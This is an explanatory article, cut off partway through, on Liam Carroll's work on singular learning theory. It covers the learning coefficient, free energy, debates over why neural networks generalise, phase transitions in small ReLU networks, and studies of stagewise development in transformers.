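# Liam Carroll on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

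## The theory Carroll set out to explain

Liam Carroll is an Australian mathematician who explains and tests singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical account of how statistical models such as neural networks learn from data. He encountered the theory as a student at the University of Melbourne, where the mathematician Daniel Murfet supervised his master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. Carroll finished the thesis in October 2021, according to his web page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*. With a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, he reworked it into five posts, "Distilling Singular Learning Theory", which appeared in June 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety. Two later posts, in November 2023 and March 2024, explain research on how structure forms inside networks during training. Carroll's LessWrong profile lists his funders as the Gradient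 Institute and Timaeus, a research group that applies SLT to AI safety.

Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proved the core theorems of singular learning theory (SLT). He published the first main results in a 2009 book that brought algebraic geometry into statistics, but few people in AI read it. Carroll wrote his sequence of posts for a summit on SLT and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), held from 19 June to 1 July 2023 (Lin, 2023, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*). In a note at the start of the first post, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Carroll wrote that Watanabe's proofs were rigorous and the product of twenty years of work, but that their implications for modern deep learning and their usefulness for alignment were "still speculative".

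### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of predictors, one for each setting of its parameters. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, and a setting w is a list of d numbers. The loss L(w) is the predictor's average error, measured as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the answer that came up. For a network that outputs a number with Gaussian noise, this is half the mean squared error plus a constant. The loss landscape is the surface whose height above each setting w is L(w).

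SLT is a Bayesian theory, so it studies a probability distribution over all settings w rather than a single trained network. We start from a prior φ(w), collect n data points, and multiply the prior at each w by e^(−nL(w)), the probability of the whole dataset under w. Rescaling the result to total one gives the posterior. Because n is in the exponent, a setting with even slightly higher loss than others loses posterior weight very quickly as n grows.

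The Fisher information matrix is a d-by-d table of how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. At a setting that predicts perfectly, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes the curvature of the loss there. Positive curvature in every direction means the setting lies at the bottom of a bowl. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the matrix is degenerate, and a small step in that direction leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

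In a regular model, such as linear regression, different settings always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is never degenerate. Carroll summarised such a model as having one best setting, a quadratic landscape around it, and a posterior that tends to a Gaussian. The Gaussian's width shrinks like 1/√n in each of the d directions, so the volume under it shrinks like n^(−d/2). Taking minus the logarithm of this volume gives a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n, and adding the misfit nL gives the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a standard statistical tool.

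Carroll's example uses 61 noisy points from a parabola. On the BIC, where lower is better, a straight line scores 63.09, a quadratic 62.80 and a cubic 64.83. A polynomial of degree 15 scores above 87, although it fits the points best. The statistician therefore picks the quadratic, but has to make that choice by comparing model classes. Within any one of these classes, every parameter setting has the same complexity, d/2, so only the fit can improve.

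Neural networks are singular models. Many different weights compute the same function: in a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, we can double the weights going into a unit, halve those coming out, and change nothing. The best settings then form curves and surfaces, and the bowl becomes a system of flat valleys. (Swapping two units also leaves the function alone, but it only makes separate copies of the same minimum, which Carroll counts as uninteresting.)

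The simplest case has two parameters and an excess loss K(w) = w₁², where excess loss means the loss above the lowest value that any predictor could reach. Since w₂ has no effect, we can drop it and get a regular model with one parameter. Dropping a parameter doesn't work for every singularity. When K(w) = ½w₁²w₂², two valleys cross at the origin. All the second derivatives vanish there, so counting the curved directions would wrongly give this model a dimension of zero, even though the loss depends on both parameters.

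### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's answer to that difficulty is the learning coefficient, λ, which Carroll's 2023 posts call the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. It measures how fast the supply of nearly perfect settings dries up as we tighten the standard. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the settings near a solution whose excess loss is below ε. For small ε this volume behaves like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and so for any fixed a between 0 and 1

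λ = lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a, as ε → 0.

For K = w², the condition K < ε holds when |w| < ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For K = w⁴, it holds when |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter, but the second becomes only 10 times shorter. A full bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, as in the regular case. For the crossing valleys, the volume shrinks like √ε times a logarithm, so λ = 1/2.

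In general λ is at most d/2, and it can differ between solutions in the same landscape. Twice λ serves as an effective number of parameters, which need not be a whole number. The w⁴ well, for example, has an effective dimension of one half. Each halving of the permitted error requires λ more bits of precision in the weights, so a solution with a low λ takes fewer extra bits to refine.

Computing λ for a real network is hard. Watanabe's general method uses Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, to rewrite any suitable loss near a singular point as a product of powers. Later work on transformers estimates λ numerically instead.

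### Free energy and the two wells

The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior weight, so low free energy means that much of the posterior lies there. Watanabe's main theorem gives its form for large n:

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the best point of the region and λ the smallest learning coefficient among its best points. The full statement adds a random term of order √(log n) and a bounded remainder. It also needs some conditions, among them independent data points and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series).

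This is the BIC with λ in place of d/2. With this change, the trade-off between fit and complexity applies to regions within a single model. Of two regions with equal loss, the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy, and the ratio of its posterior weight to the other's grows as n raised to the difference between their λ values. This is what Carroll means by Occam's razor, the rule that the simpler of two equally good explanations is preferable. When the losses differ, the less accurate region can still hold most of the posterior while n is small if its λ is lower. As n increases, the more accurate region eventually holds most of it, because the loss term grows with n and the complexity term only with log n.

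Two separate wells in one dimension illustrate this. With w measured from each well's centre, let the excess loss be w² in the first well and 0.01 + w⁴ in the second. The first well contains a perfect solution with λ = 1/2, and the second contains a slightly wrong one with λ = 1/4. To leading order, their free energies are ½ log n and 0.01n + ¼ log n.

| Data points n | F, accurate well | F, flat well | Posterior odds, flat to accurate |
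|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.61 | 1.05 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 120 | 2.39 | 2.40 | about even |
| 500 | 3.11 | 6.55 | 1 to 31 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 11.73 | 1 to 3,900 |

The flat well loses its lead near n = 120, where 0.01n overtakes ¼ log n. Doing the integrals exactly, with a flat prior, moves the crossing only to about 122. The flat well's lead is never more than about 1.7 to 1, and after the crossing its share of the posterior falls quickly.

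Carroll's own example starts from K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, which has a perfect solution at −1 with λ = 1/2 and another at 1 with λ = 1/4. More of the posterior lies near 1, as the formula predicts. He then raised the minimum at 1 by 0.1 and found by numerical integration that the region around 1 still holds more of the posterior until about n = 17, after which the region around −1 holds more.

The switch does occur, but λ does not quite explain it. The alteration also gives the raised minimum a positive second derivative, of about 1.5 against about 46 at the accurate minimum, so both minima are strictly quadratic and have λ = 1/2. The value 1/4 holds only approximately, at distances where the fourth-power term dominates. Even with λ = 1/4, the formula would predict no switch to leading order, because 0.1n exceeds ¼ log n for every n. The raised minimum is favoured at small n because its well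 is much wider, and the formula omits the remainder, which is where the width enters. Carroll warned in a footnote that the formula approximates this example badly at small n.

### Does this explain generalisation?

The same formula also links λ to generalisation. In Bayesian learning, the expected error on the next data point equals the average increase in free energy when that point is added. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n per point, the expected error is close to L + λ/n, so a lower λ means lower error on new data. Carroll offered this as help with the well-known puzzle of why large networks usually do well on data they have not seen, even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training data, including data with random labels. He titled the post "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor".

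One early complaint was that this explanation doesn't need algebraic geometry. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Ege Erdil (2023) treated a network as N bits of parameters and counted how many of the 2^N settings compute each function f. Erdil defined the complexity c(f) as N log 2 minus the logarithm of that count. If training lands on settings with probability proportional to e^(−βL), for some constant β, then the chance of ending up with f is proportional to e^(−c(f) − βL(f)). A simple function fixes few bits, so many settings compute it, and training is more likely to reach it than a complex function with the same loss. Erdil added that real networks run on finite-precision numbers, so the discrete picture may be the more realistic one.

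A defender of SLT replied that the volume definition of λ is essentially this count, and that the discrete version is harder to work with because c(f) depends on details of floating-point arithmetic. Another gave the example of the function θ₁θ₂x with loss θ₁²θ₂². Every setting in which either parameter is zero computes the same function, so a count per function cannot rank these settings, whereas under SLT the posterior concentrates where the lines θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0 cross. Erdil answered that a suitable grid recovers the preference for the crossing, and asked why anyone interested in generalisation should care which of several identical networks training reaches. In a separate comment, *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, another defender wrote that SLT is commonly mistaken for counting symmetries, and that the interesting part is local singular structure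 and how it unfolds in phase transitions.

Erdil seems to be right about the basic intuition. λ adds a rate, which describes how the balance between two imperfect regions shifts as n grows. Any claim about transitions needs this rate, and a count at one fixed resolution does not provide it.

A reader of *DSLT 0* objected to Carroll's contrast between classical theory, which he said counts parameters, and SLT, which counts something smaller. The reader called this "a bit of a strawman", because Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) theory, which is central to the classical account of generalisation, depends on how many distinct behaviours a model class can produce, not on how many parameters it has. The reader conceded that VC theory also fails to explain neural networks. Nobody answered the comment in the thread. The objection is partly fair, since Carroll's contrast holds for the BIC, whose formula includes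 the number of parameters d, but not for classical learning theory as a whole.

The most developed criticism came in November 2023 from Joar Skalse, who had attended the June summit. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argued that a learner's bias towards some functions over others comes from its prior and from the map that takes parameters to functions, and that SLT abstracts away from both. His example was a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters, in which one coefficient is a single parameter, the next a product of two, and so on up to a product of five. Skalse claimed that there are more free directions around the complicated polynomials than around the simple ones, so the learner favours the complicated ones and generalises badly, even though every assumption of SLT holds.

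Strictly, Skalse's example needs correcting. As with the crossing valleys, a squared product of several parameters has λ = 1/2, the same as one squared parameter, and the extra factors change only a logarithm. But a smaller model, f(x) = (1 − a³)x² with one parameter a, does support his point. At a = 0 the function is x² and the excess loss grows like a⁶, so λ = 1/6. At a = 1 the function is zero everywhere and λ = 1/2. By the learning coefficient, the parabola is therefore simpler than the constant zero. Murfet, replying to Skalse, granted that such models exist, but said that λ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a given model and was never meant as a model-free measure of how complicated a function is.

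Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought the charge of abstraction was mistaken. λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter map, and Skalse's example works only because λ reflects the awkward map. Forré also contrasted λ/n, an average-case result, with VC theory, which gives worst-case results. He is right about the definition of λ, but Skalse's conclusion still stands. Watanabe's theorem holds for any suitable map, good or bad, so it does not by itself show that neural networks have a good one.

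Murfet then divided the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He thought SLT comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and about the step from Bayesian learning to the gradient-based training that engineers use. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data we care about, which he said existing results are "far from resolving". The theory turns this second question into the question of why neural networks on natural data reach solutions with low loss and low λ (along with a second quantity, the singular fluctuation). Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

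Carroll defended his title as ambiguous enough. He said he could have written that networks *can* obey Occam's razor, but linear regression can too if we set its higher coefficients to zero, even though its posterior does not concentrate on those settings. He added that almost nobody had heard of SLT, and he preferred to catch attention first and qualify later. He called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track ordinary simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed on both points but noted that this expectation is an extra assumption that does not follow from the theorems. Carroll had told another critic under the original post that he was not claiming to prove why particular architectures do better, "(yet)", as his collected comments show. Murfet was more critical of the presentation. He had met people at the summit who believed that SLT had settled the question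 about neural networks, and he accepted that the expository posts did too little to prevent this. The claim that SLT "explains why neural networks generalize" still appears in the summary that accompanies a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

One commenter on Skalse's post tried to fill in the missing assumption. Suppose a network three units wide generated the data and we fit one four units wide. The spare unit can then vary without changing the function, which lowers λ, so data from narrow networks yields solutions that are simple in SLT's sense. Skalse objected that this assumes the world already suits neural networks.

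In Skalse's own explanation, the bias comes from the parameter map: functions with short descriptions take up exponentially more of parameter space. Experiments support looking for the bias there. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the architecture's built-in prior over functions, combined it with an estimate of how well functions of each kind fit the data, and accurately predicted which functions trained networks learn on Boolean classification tasks. But another commenter noted that the general theorem behind Skalse's account only sets an upper limit on the share of parameter space that complicated functions can have. That limit applies to every simple parameter map, including those of models that generalise poorly, so it also doesn't explain what is special about neural networks.

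In the later *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that real networks ever reach the regime where it applies. The theorem fixes the number of parameters and lets n go to infinity, but real networks have enormous numbers of parameters, and in the worst case the data required grows exponentially with that number. Almost any small imperfection in the loss also makes a flat minimum quadratic again, so the true limit is the regular one. Carroll's raised well, with its small but positive curvature, is a small example. Vaintrob's larger example is a weight matrix whose singular values (the strengths of its independent components) decrease gradually, with no clear gap between the large ones and zero. Vaintrob argues that if we round the small ones down to zero and apply the formula, even the growth of the free energy with n is wrong.

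Vaintrob still rates the experiments done under SLT's name highly. Murfet considers how far the asymptotic results apply to be an empirical question, and results from small models had so far been encouraging. He told Skalse that he now valued SLT less for addressing the generalisation puzzle than for helping to understand phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse thinks the theory is oversold but agreed that it could be useful for that purpose.

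## Phase transitions in very small networks

Carroll's master's thesis looked for phase transitions in networks with two or three hidden units, which are small enough that one can work out all the best parameter settings by hand.

### Phases and two kinds of transition

Carroll took his vocabulary from physics. Water stays liquid over a wide range of temperatures, but at 100°C its state of lowest free energy switches from liquid to gas. In learning, a phase is a region of parameter space around a singularity of interest. Such a singularity is a point where the loss has zero slope and the landscape has a distinctive local shape. Each phase has its own balance of loss and λ. A phase transition is a sharp change in the posterior as we vary some quantity, such as the number of data points, the prior, or the true function that generates the data.

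In a first-order transition, the region of lowest free energy switches from one phase to another, as happens near n = 17 in Carroll's raised well example. He calls a transition second-order when the set of phases changes because two merge or one appears or disappears.

His example of a merge is

K(w) = (w + (1 − θ))² (w − (1 − θ))⁴.

For θ below 1 there are two perfect solutions, one at −(1 − θ) with λ = 1/2 and one at 1 − θ with λ = 1/4. As θ increases they move towards each other, and at θ = 1 they meet at the origin. The function is then w⁶, whose single solution has a lower λ of 1/6. With finite data, the posterior stops clearly separating the two solutions before they meet. The barrier between them has height 1.4(1 − θ)⁶, so with 1,000 data points and a flat prior, the posterior density at the top of the barrier is only a factor of e lower than at the solutions when θ is about 0.7. Carroll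 conceded in a footnote that calling them separate phases near the merge is a little misleading.

Carroll uses "second-order" more loosely than physicists do. In physics, a transition is second-order if the first derivative of the total free energy is continuous there while a second derivative jumps or diverges. Carroll mentions derivatives too, but in practice he classifies transitions by what happens to the individual wells. A well that holds almost none of the posterior can vanish with no visible effect on the total free energy, which a physicist would call the end of a metastable state. The merge doesn't fit the physics definition well either, because the coefficient of log n in the free energy itself jumps from 1/4 to 1/6 at θ = 1. At any finite n, though, the free energy in this example is a smooth function of θ.

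### The symmetries of two-layer ReLU networks

To study phases in a network, we first need to know its solutions. Carroll's networks have two inputs and d hidden nodes, and compute

f(x) = c + Σ qᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Node i has two incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight qᵢ, so with the constant c there are 4d + 1 parameters. Each node is off on one side of a line in the input plane and on along the other side. Carroll supposed that a network of the same kind generated the data, and proved that four symmetries account for all the settings that reproduce it exactly:

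- Scaling: we can trade a node's incoming weights and bias against its outgoing weight. This works at every setting, so the Fisher matrix is degenerate everywhere.
- Permutation: we can swap two nodes.
- Node degeneracy: if the model has more nodes than the function needs, a spare node can shrink to zero or share another node's line. For example, ReLU(x) equals ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) whenever w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and add up to 1.
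- Orientation reversal: a group of nodes can exchange their on and off sides if their slopes qᵢwᵢ add up to zero. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 is the same function as ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1).

Scaling and permutation symmetries exist for any true function, but node degeneracy and orientation reversal yield exact solutions only for special ones. Carroll compares the distinct phases that these last two symmetries produce.

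The proof assumes that inputs can come from the whole plane and that the true network has no redundant nodes. Carroll's experiments drew inputs from a square, which allows further solutions, such as one where a node never turns on because its line lies outside the square. He pointed out this complication and set it aside.

### The two thesis experiments

Carroll produced his transitions by changing the true network by hand. At each setting he sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which explores parameter space by simulating the motion of a particle. He averaged four trials of 20,000 samples each and used a standard normal prior on every parameter. He multiplied each wᵢ by the size of qᵢ to remove the scaling symmetry, and plotted all the nodes on the same axes to remove the permutation symmetry.

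In the first experiment the true network has two nodes, with weights (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 0 they point in opposite directions. As θ increases they rotate towards each other, and at π/2 (about 1.57) they coincide, so one node with a weight twice as long can replace them. Carroll compared a two-node phase, where both weights have length near 1, with a one-node phase, where one has length near 0 and the other near 2. The posterior switched to the one-node phase at θ ≈ 1.26, when the true weights were still about 36 degrees apart, so the one-node solution was only approximately right.

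Carroll explained the early switch by counting parameters. A ReLU function has a corner, so the loss is not analytic and λ is not well defined. He instead used Watanabe's bound for ReLU networks, which replaces λ with half the parameter count of the smallest network that can compute the true function. Below π/2 that network has two nodes and 9 parameters, and at π/2 it has one node and 5. If we treat 9/2 and 5/2 as learning coefficients, the one-node phase has the lower free energy once its excess loss is below 2 log n / n, which happens before the excess loss reaches zero. But Watanabe's result gives only an upper bound on the free energy, so it makes an early switch plausible but does not predict the value 1.26.

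Carroll found very little of the posterior in the two-node phase at π/2, which he thought might surprise readers. The result is probably due in part to how he defined the phase. The exact two-node solutions can divide a total weight of 2 in any proportion, but he counted only those that divide it almost equally.

The second experiment has three nodes, with true weights 120 degrees apart. The weights add up to zero, so reversing all three gives another exact solution. In a central triangle of the input plane, every node is off in the original solution, while in the reversed one every node is on and their slopes cancel. Carroll called the reversed solution the weight-annihilation phase, though he later agreed with a reader that "weight-cancellation" was a better name. He then lengthened one of the true weights by a factor ϑ, increasing it from 1 to 3, so the slopes no longer cancel.

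The posterior never preferred the weight-annihilation phase, even at ϑ = 1, where both solutions are exact. Near ϑ = 2 the phase disappeared from the samples. Carroll counts this as a second-order transition, but a physicist probably would not, since the phase that vanished was never dominant. A calculation on a simpler network suggested to him that errors in the central region decide the preference. That makes sense, because a small error in any reversed node changes the output there, while the original nodes are all off. He speculated that the two phases have the same learning coefficient λ and differ only in lower-order terms, in which case λ does not explain the preference.

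Sampling methods were not accurate enough to estimate λ or the free energy in either experiment, so Carroll judged the phases by where the samples fell. He also thought the prior, which is centred on zero, might favour the one-node solution. At π/2 the smallest possible sum of squared parameters is about 4.2 for both solutions, so the prior's highest value is the same for both. The prior could still matter through the volume around each solution. With a flatter prior Carroll saw the same preference, but the sampling chains became unstable and produced settings with very high loss, and he did not pursue it. He described the results as a "seed" from which to generalise to deeper networks.

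### From the posterior to training

Carroll himself pointed out that his experiments differ from how engineers train networks, which is by SGD. SLT describes how the posterior changes as the amount of data grows and does not involve time, whereas SGD moves a single network step by step over a fixed landscape. A reader suggested, and Carroll broadly agreed, that the gap is smaller for modern transformers, which often see each training example only once, so that training time and the amount of data increase together. Even then, the posterior can shift to a distant region as the data grow, while SGD has to find a path there. The gap remains open, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly" applicable to SGD.

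In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the two processes in one small system. Carroll is not an author of the paper, but he gave feedback on it and explained it with Edmund Lau in the post "Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition".

The system is an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. It has six inputs and two hidden dimensions, and computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each data point has a single non-zero input, chosen at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The matrix W has one column per input, so we can draw its columns as six arrows in a plane. Giving each input its own direction lets the network tell the inputs apart, but with six arrows in two dimensions, some must interfere. Negative biases suppress part of this interference.

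Chen and colleagues found that regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. In a pentagon, five arrows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions and the network ignores the sixth input. They catalogued 18 families of such solutions, without claiming to have found them all. For three of them they derived λ exactly:

| Solution | λ | Loss | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
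| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.0618 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 | 6.38 |

Here λ is half the number of directions in parameter space that affect the loss. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating all the arrows together has no effect, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and λ = 17/2. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 14/2.

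The hexagon has a lower loss but a higher λ than the pentagon, so the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon as n increases. With the values in the table, the free energies cross at n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten random datasets at each size in a range, sorted the samples by the number of corners and positive biases, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. Carroll and Lau presented this as the first empirical confirmation of SLT's predictions about phase transitions outside synthetic examples. The autoencoder's data are also synthetic, but the test is stricter than those in the thesis because it checks a numerical prediction.

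How impressive the agreement is depends on the constant term, without which the predicted crossing moves to about 445. The theory does not supply this constant, so Chen and colleagues approximated it by the contribution of the prior, which penalises the hexagon's longer arrows. The paper's formulas are also inconsistent, since the stated likelihood has a factor of one half in front of the squared error but the loss values do not. Including the factor would put the crossing near 1,300, so the sampling runs presumably left it out. Below about n = 400 the samples spread too widely to sort reliably, and at n = 4,000 the chains got stuck near where they started.

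For the comparison with SGD, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 data points. One set of runs began near a four-sided solution with high loss, to make transitions easier to see, and another 400 runs began at samples from the posterior at n = 100. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the catalogued polygons and dropped suddenly between them. In one typical run, the network went from one four-sided solution to another and then grew a fifth arrow. The estimated λ rose at each drop in loss. Some estimates for highly degenerate solutions were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient, although their order still seemed right.

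From this they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that when SGD moves from one phase to another, the posterior also moves between the same two phases at some sample size. If we ignore the constants, this requires λ to increase whenever the loss falls, and each later transition in a sequence to reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ. The loss falls by about 0.018 per unit from a four-sided solution to the pentagon, and by about 0.005 per unit in the next step, to the pentagon with a positive sixth bias.

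The results fit the hypothesis, but they are not a strong test of it. None of the SGD transitions in the paper goes further than a pentagon, although the step from pentagon to hexagon is the one that the posterior samples show most clearly. This does not refute the hypothesis, which does not require every Bayesian transition to have a counterpart in training. It does mean that the two processes can end in different places, since most of the posterior is at the hexagon with 1,000 data points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier may separate the pentagon and hexagon regions, or that the step may just be rare.

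For the transitions that SGD did make, the evidence for a Bayesian counterpart comes mostly from free energy curves that use estimated values of λ. Two cases were inconclusive. The step from a four-sided solution to the pentagon has a predicted critical size of about 380, just inside the range where the sampling is unreliable. The rising λ could also have another explanation, since earlier work on simpler networks had found, without using a posterior, that gradient descent moves from simple solutions to more complex ones. In 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* still described the link to SGD in larger systems as conjectural.

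The free energy can also fall if λ falls while the loss stays the same. Carroll guessed that this happens many times during grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes up a similar idea and gives exact formulas for λ at memorising and generalising solutions of shallow networks with quadratic units.

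In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) proposed a mechanism for such moves, based on gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction and a very small learning rate. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero along both axes. A network that starts on the axis x₂ = 0, where λ = 1/2, drifts to the origin, moves onto the axis x₁ = 0, where λ = 1/4, and stays there. Larsson derived a similar pull towards lower λ for analytic losses in general, but did not prove that the noisy process converges to this limiting motion. The noise in real SGD is not equal in every direction, and ReLU networks like those in Carroll's thesis do not meet the requirement that the loss be analytic.

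## Measuring how transformers develop during training

Carroll co-authored two studies that estimate λ numerically for small transformers, because nobody can list the solutions of a network with millions of parameters by hand or calculate λ for them exactly. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads let each position use information from earlier positions.

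In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the training of two transformers into stages according to the rise and fall of λ. The paper first appeared as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, and the journal TMLR published it in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Carroll helped with the coding, experiments and analysis for one of the two transformers. He then led *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a study of why some transformers learn a general method and later stop using it.

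### Estimating the learning coefficient

Both studies use an estimator from Edmund Lau, Murfet and three co-authors. We start at the network's current parameters w* and take thousands of small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise. In the long run, these steps sample settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

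where γ sets the strength of the pull and nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

This works because, by the volume definition of λ, the density of parameter settings at excess loss ε near a minimum is proportional to ε^(λ−1). If we weight that density by e^(−nβε), the average of ε is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. When the loss landscape has many flat directions, the noise can move the parameters far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

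The theory defines λ only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler might then drift downhill, which could make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull towards w* gives stable estimates throughout training, but they list the explanation as an open problem. One possibility they suggest is that the estimator measures λ for a landscape other than the loss, in which the current parameters are at a critical point.

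The measurement also differs from the theory in scale. λ is defined in the limit where the excess loss goes to zero, while a sampler with a finite nβ visits settings whose loss is noticeably higher than at w*. The standard choice is nβ = n/log n, but with large n this requires tiny steps and very long chains, so both studies used smaller values, with Carroll and colleagues using 30. The results are therefore more useful for comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the network) than as exact values of λ.

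### Two transformers with five stages each

Hoogland and colleagues studied two transformers. The first is a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. The second has about 50,000 parameters and does regression "in context". Each input is a list of example pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule, y = t·x plus noise, with a new t for each list. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it, without changing its parameters.

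To find the stages, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of estimated λ and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. They then searched for changes in each network that coincided with the stages between plateaus.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses position; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
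| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; in-context learning appears |
| Language 5 | after 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero whatever the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; some weights shrink to zero |
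| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same continues and spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | after 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The heads in the third and fourth language stages make up an induction circuit, which earlier researchers had found in similar models. A previous-token head gives each position information about the token before it. An induction head then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, once an unusual surname has appeared in a text, the model can complete it from its first piece. The heads of this circuit began to connect in the second stage, before the connection was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

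The stages are reproducible. In five training runs from different random starts, the first four language stages appeared every time, and the regression stages hardly varied. The estimates also reveal boundaries between stages that simpler measurements miss. In the regression model, statistics based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the four boundaries. The estimates improve less on the ordinary loss curve, which clearly shows two of the four.

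It is harder to judge how much the matches between stages and changes prove, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries. A network changes in so many ways during training that some changes would probably coincide with any set of boundaries. The induction circuit is the best evidence, since the methods for measuring it came from earlier work. Hoogland and colleagues call their results two case studies and do not expect every transformer to pass through the same stages. They also say they have not established a causal link between λ and the structures that form, so the word "Drives" in their title is too strong.

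The falls in λ are the least understood part. The estimate fell in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages, whereas in the standard account of Bayesian phase transitions λ rises as the loss falls. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues suggest that shrinking weights are partly responsible. If a weight that multiplies a signal reaches zero, later weights that act on that signal no longer matter, and λ drops. But this argument requires weights of exactly zero, and the real ones are only small. The preference for low λ at equal loss does not fully explain the falls either, because an ideal Bayesian learner would never have settled on the more complex solution.

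### The transient ridge experiment

Carroll's own study uses the same kind of regression task but limits the number of hidden rules. Each rule, or task, t is a list of eight numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and each sequence has 16 example pairs. Before training, Carroll and colleagues fixed a set of M tasks, and every training sequence used one of them. They call M the task diversity. A network can then do well in two ways:

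- Ridge regression estimates the task from the examples alone. If the rows of X are the inputs so far, Y holds the outputs and σ² is the noise variance, the estimate is (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY. This is the best possible method when every sequence has a new Gaussian task.
- The memorising predictor, dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), takes a weighted average of the M training tasks. Task m gets a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far. This is the best possible method on the training tasks, but it fails on new ones.

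With M = 1, for instance, the memorising predictor uses the correct task even before it is given any examples, while ridge starts by predicting zero. As M grows, the two predictors become more alike, but for any finite M the memorising one has a slightly lower loss on the training distribution.

Allan Raventós and colleagues had already found that, in this setting, fully trained transformers memorise when M is small and use ridge when M is large. Madhur Panwar and colleagues had also found that for some values of M in between, performance on new tasks first improves and then gets worse during training. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge", because the network approaches ridge and then moves away from it.

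Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, at 23 values of M from 1 to 32,768 and with unlimited tasks. All the networks started from the same parameters. To compare the networks' paths, they gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all based on a task that every training set contained. Each checkpoint made 16 predictions per sequence, and together these 8,192 numbers form one point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The researchers then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the points from all the runs together to find the directions in which the points vary most.

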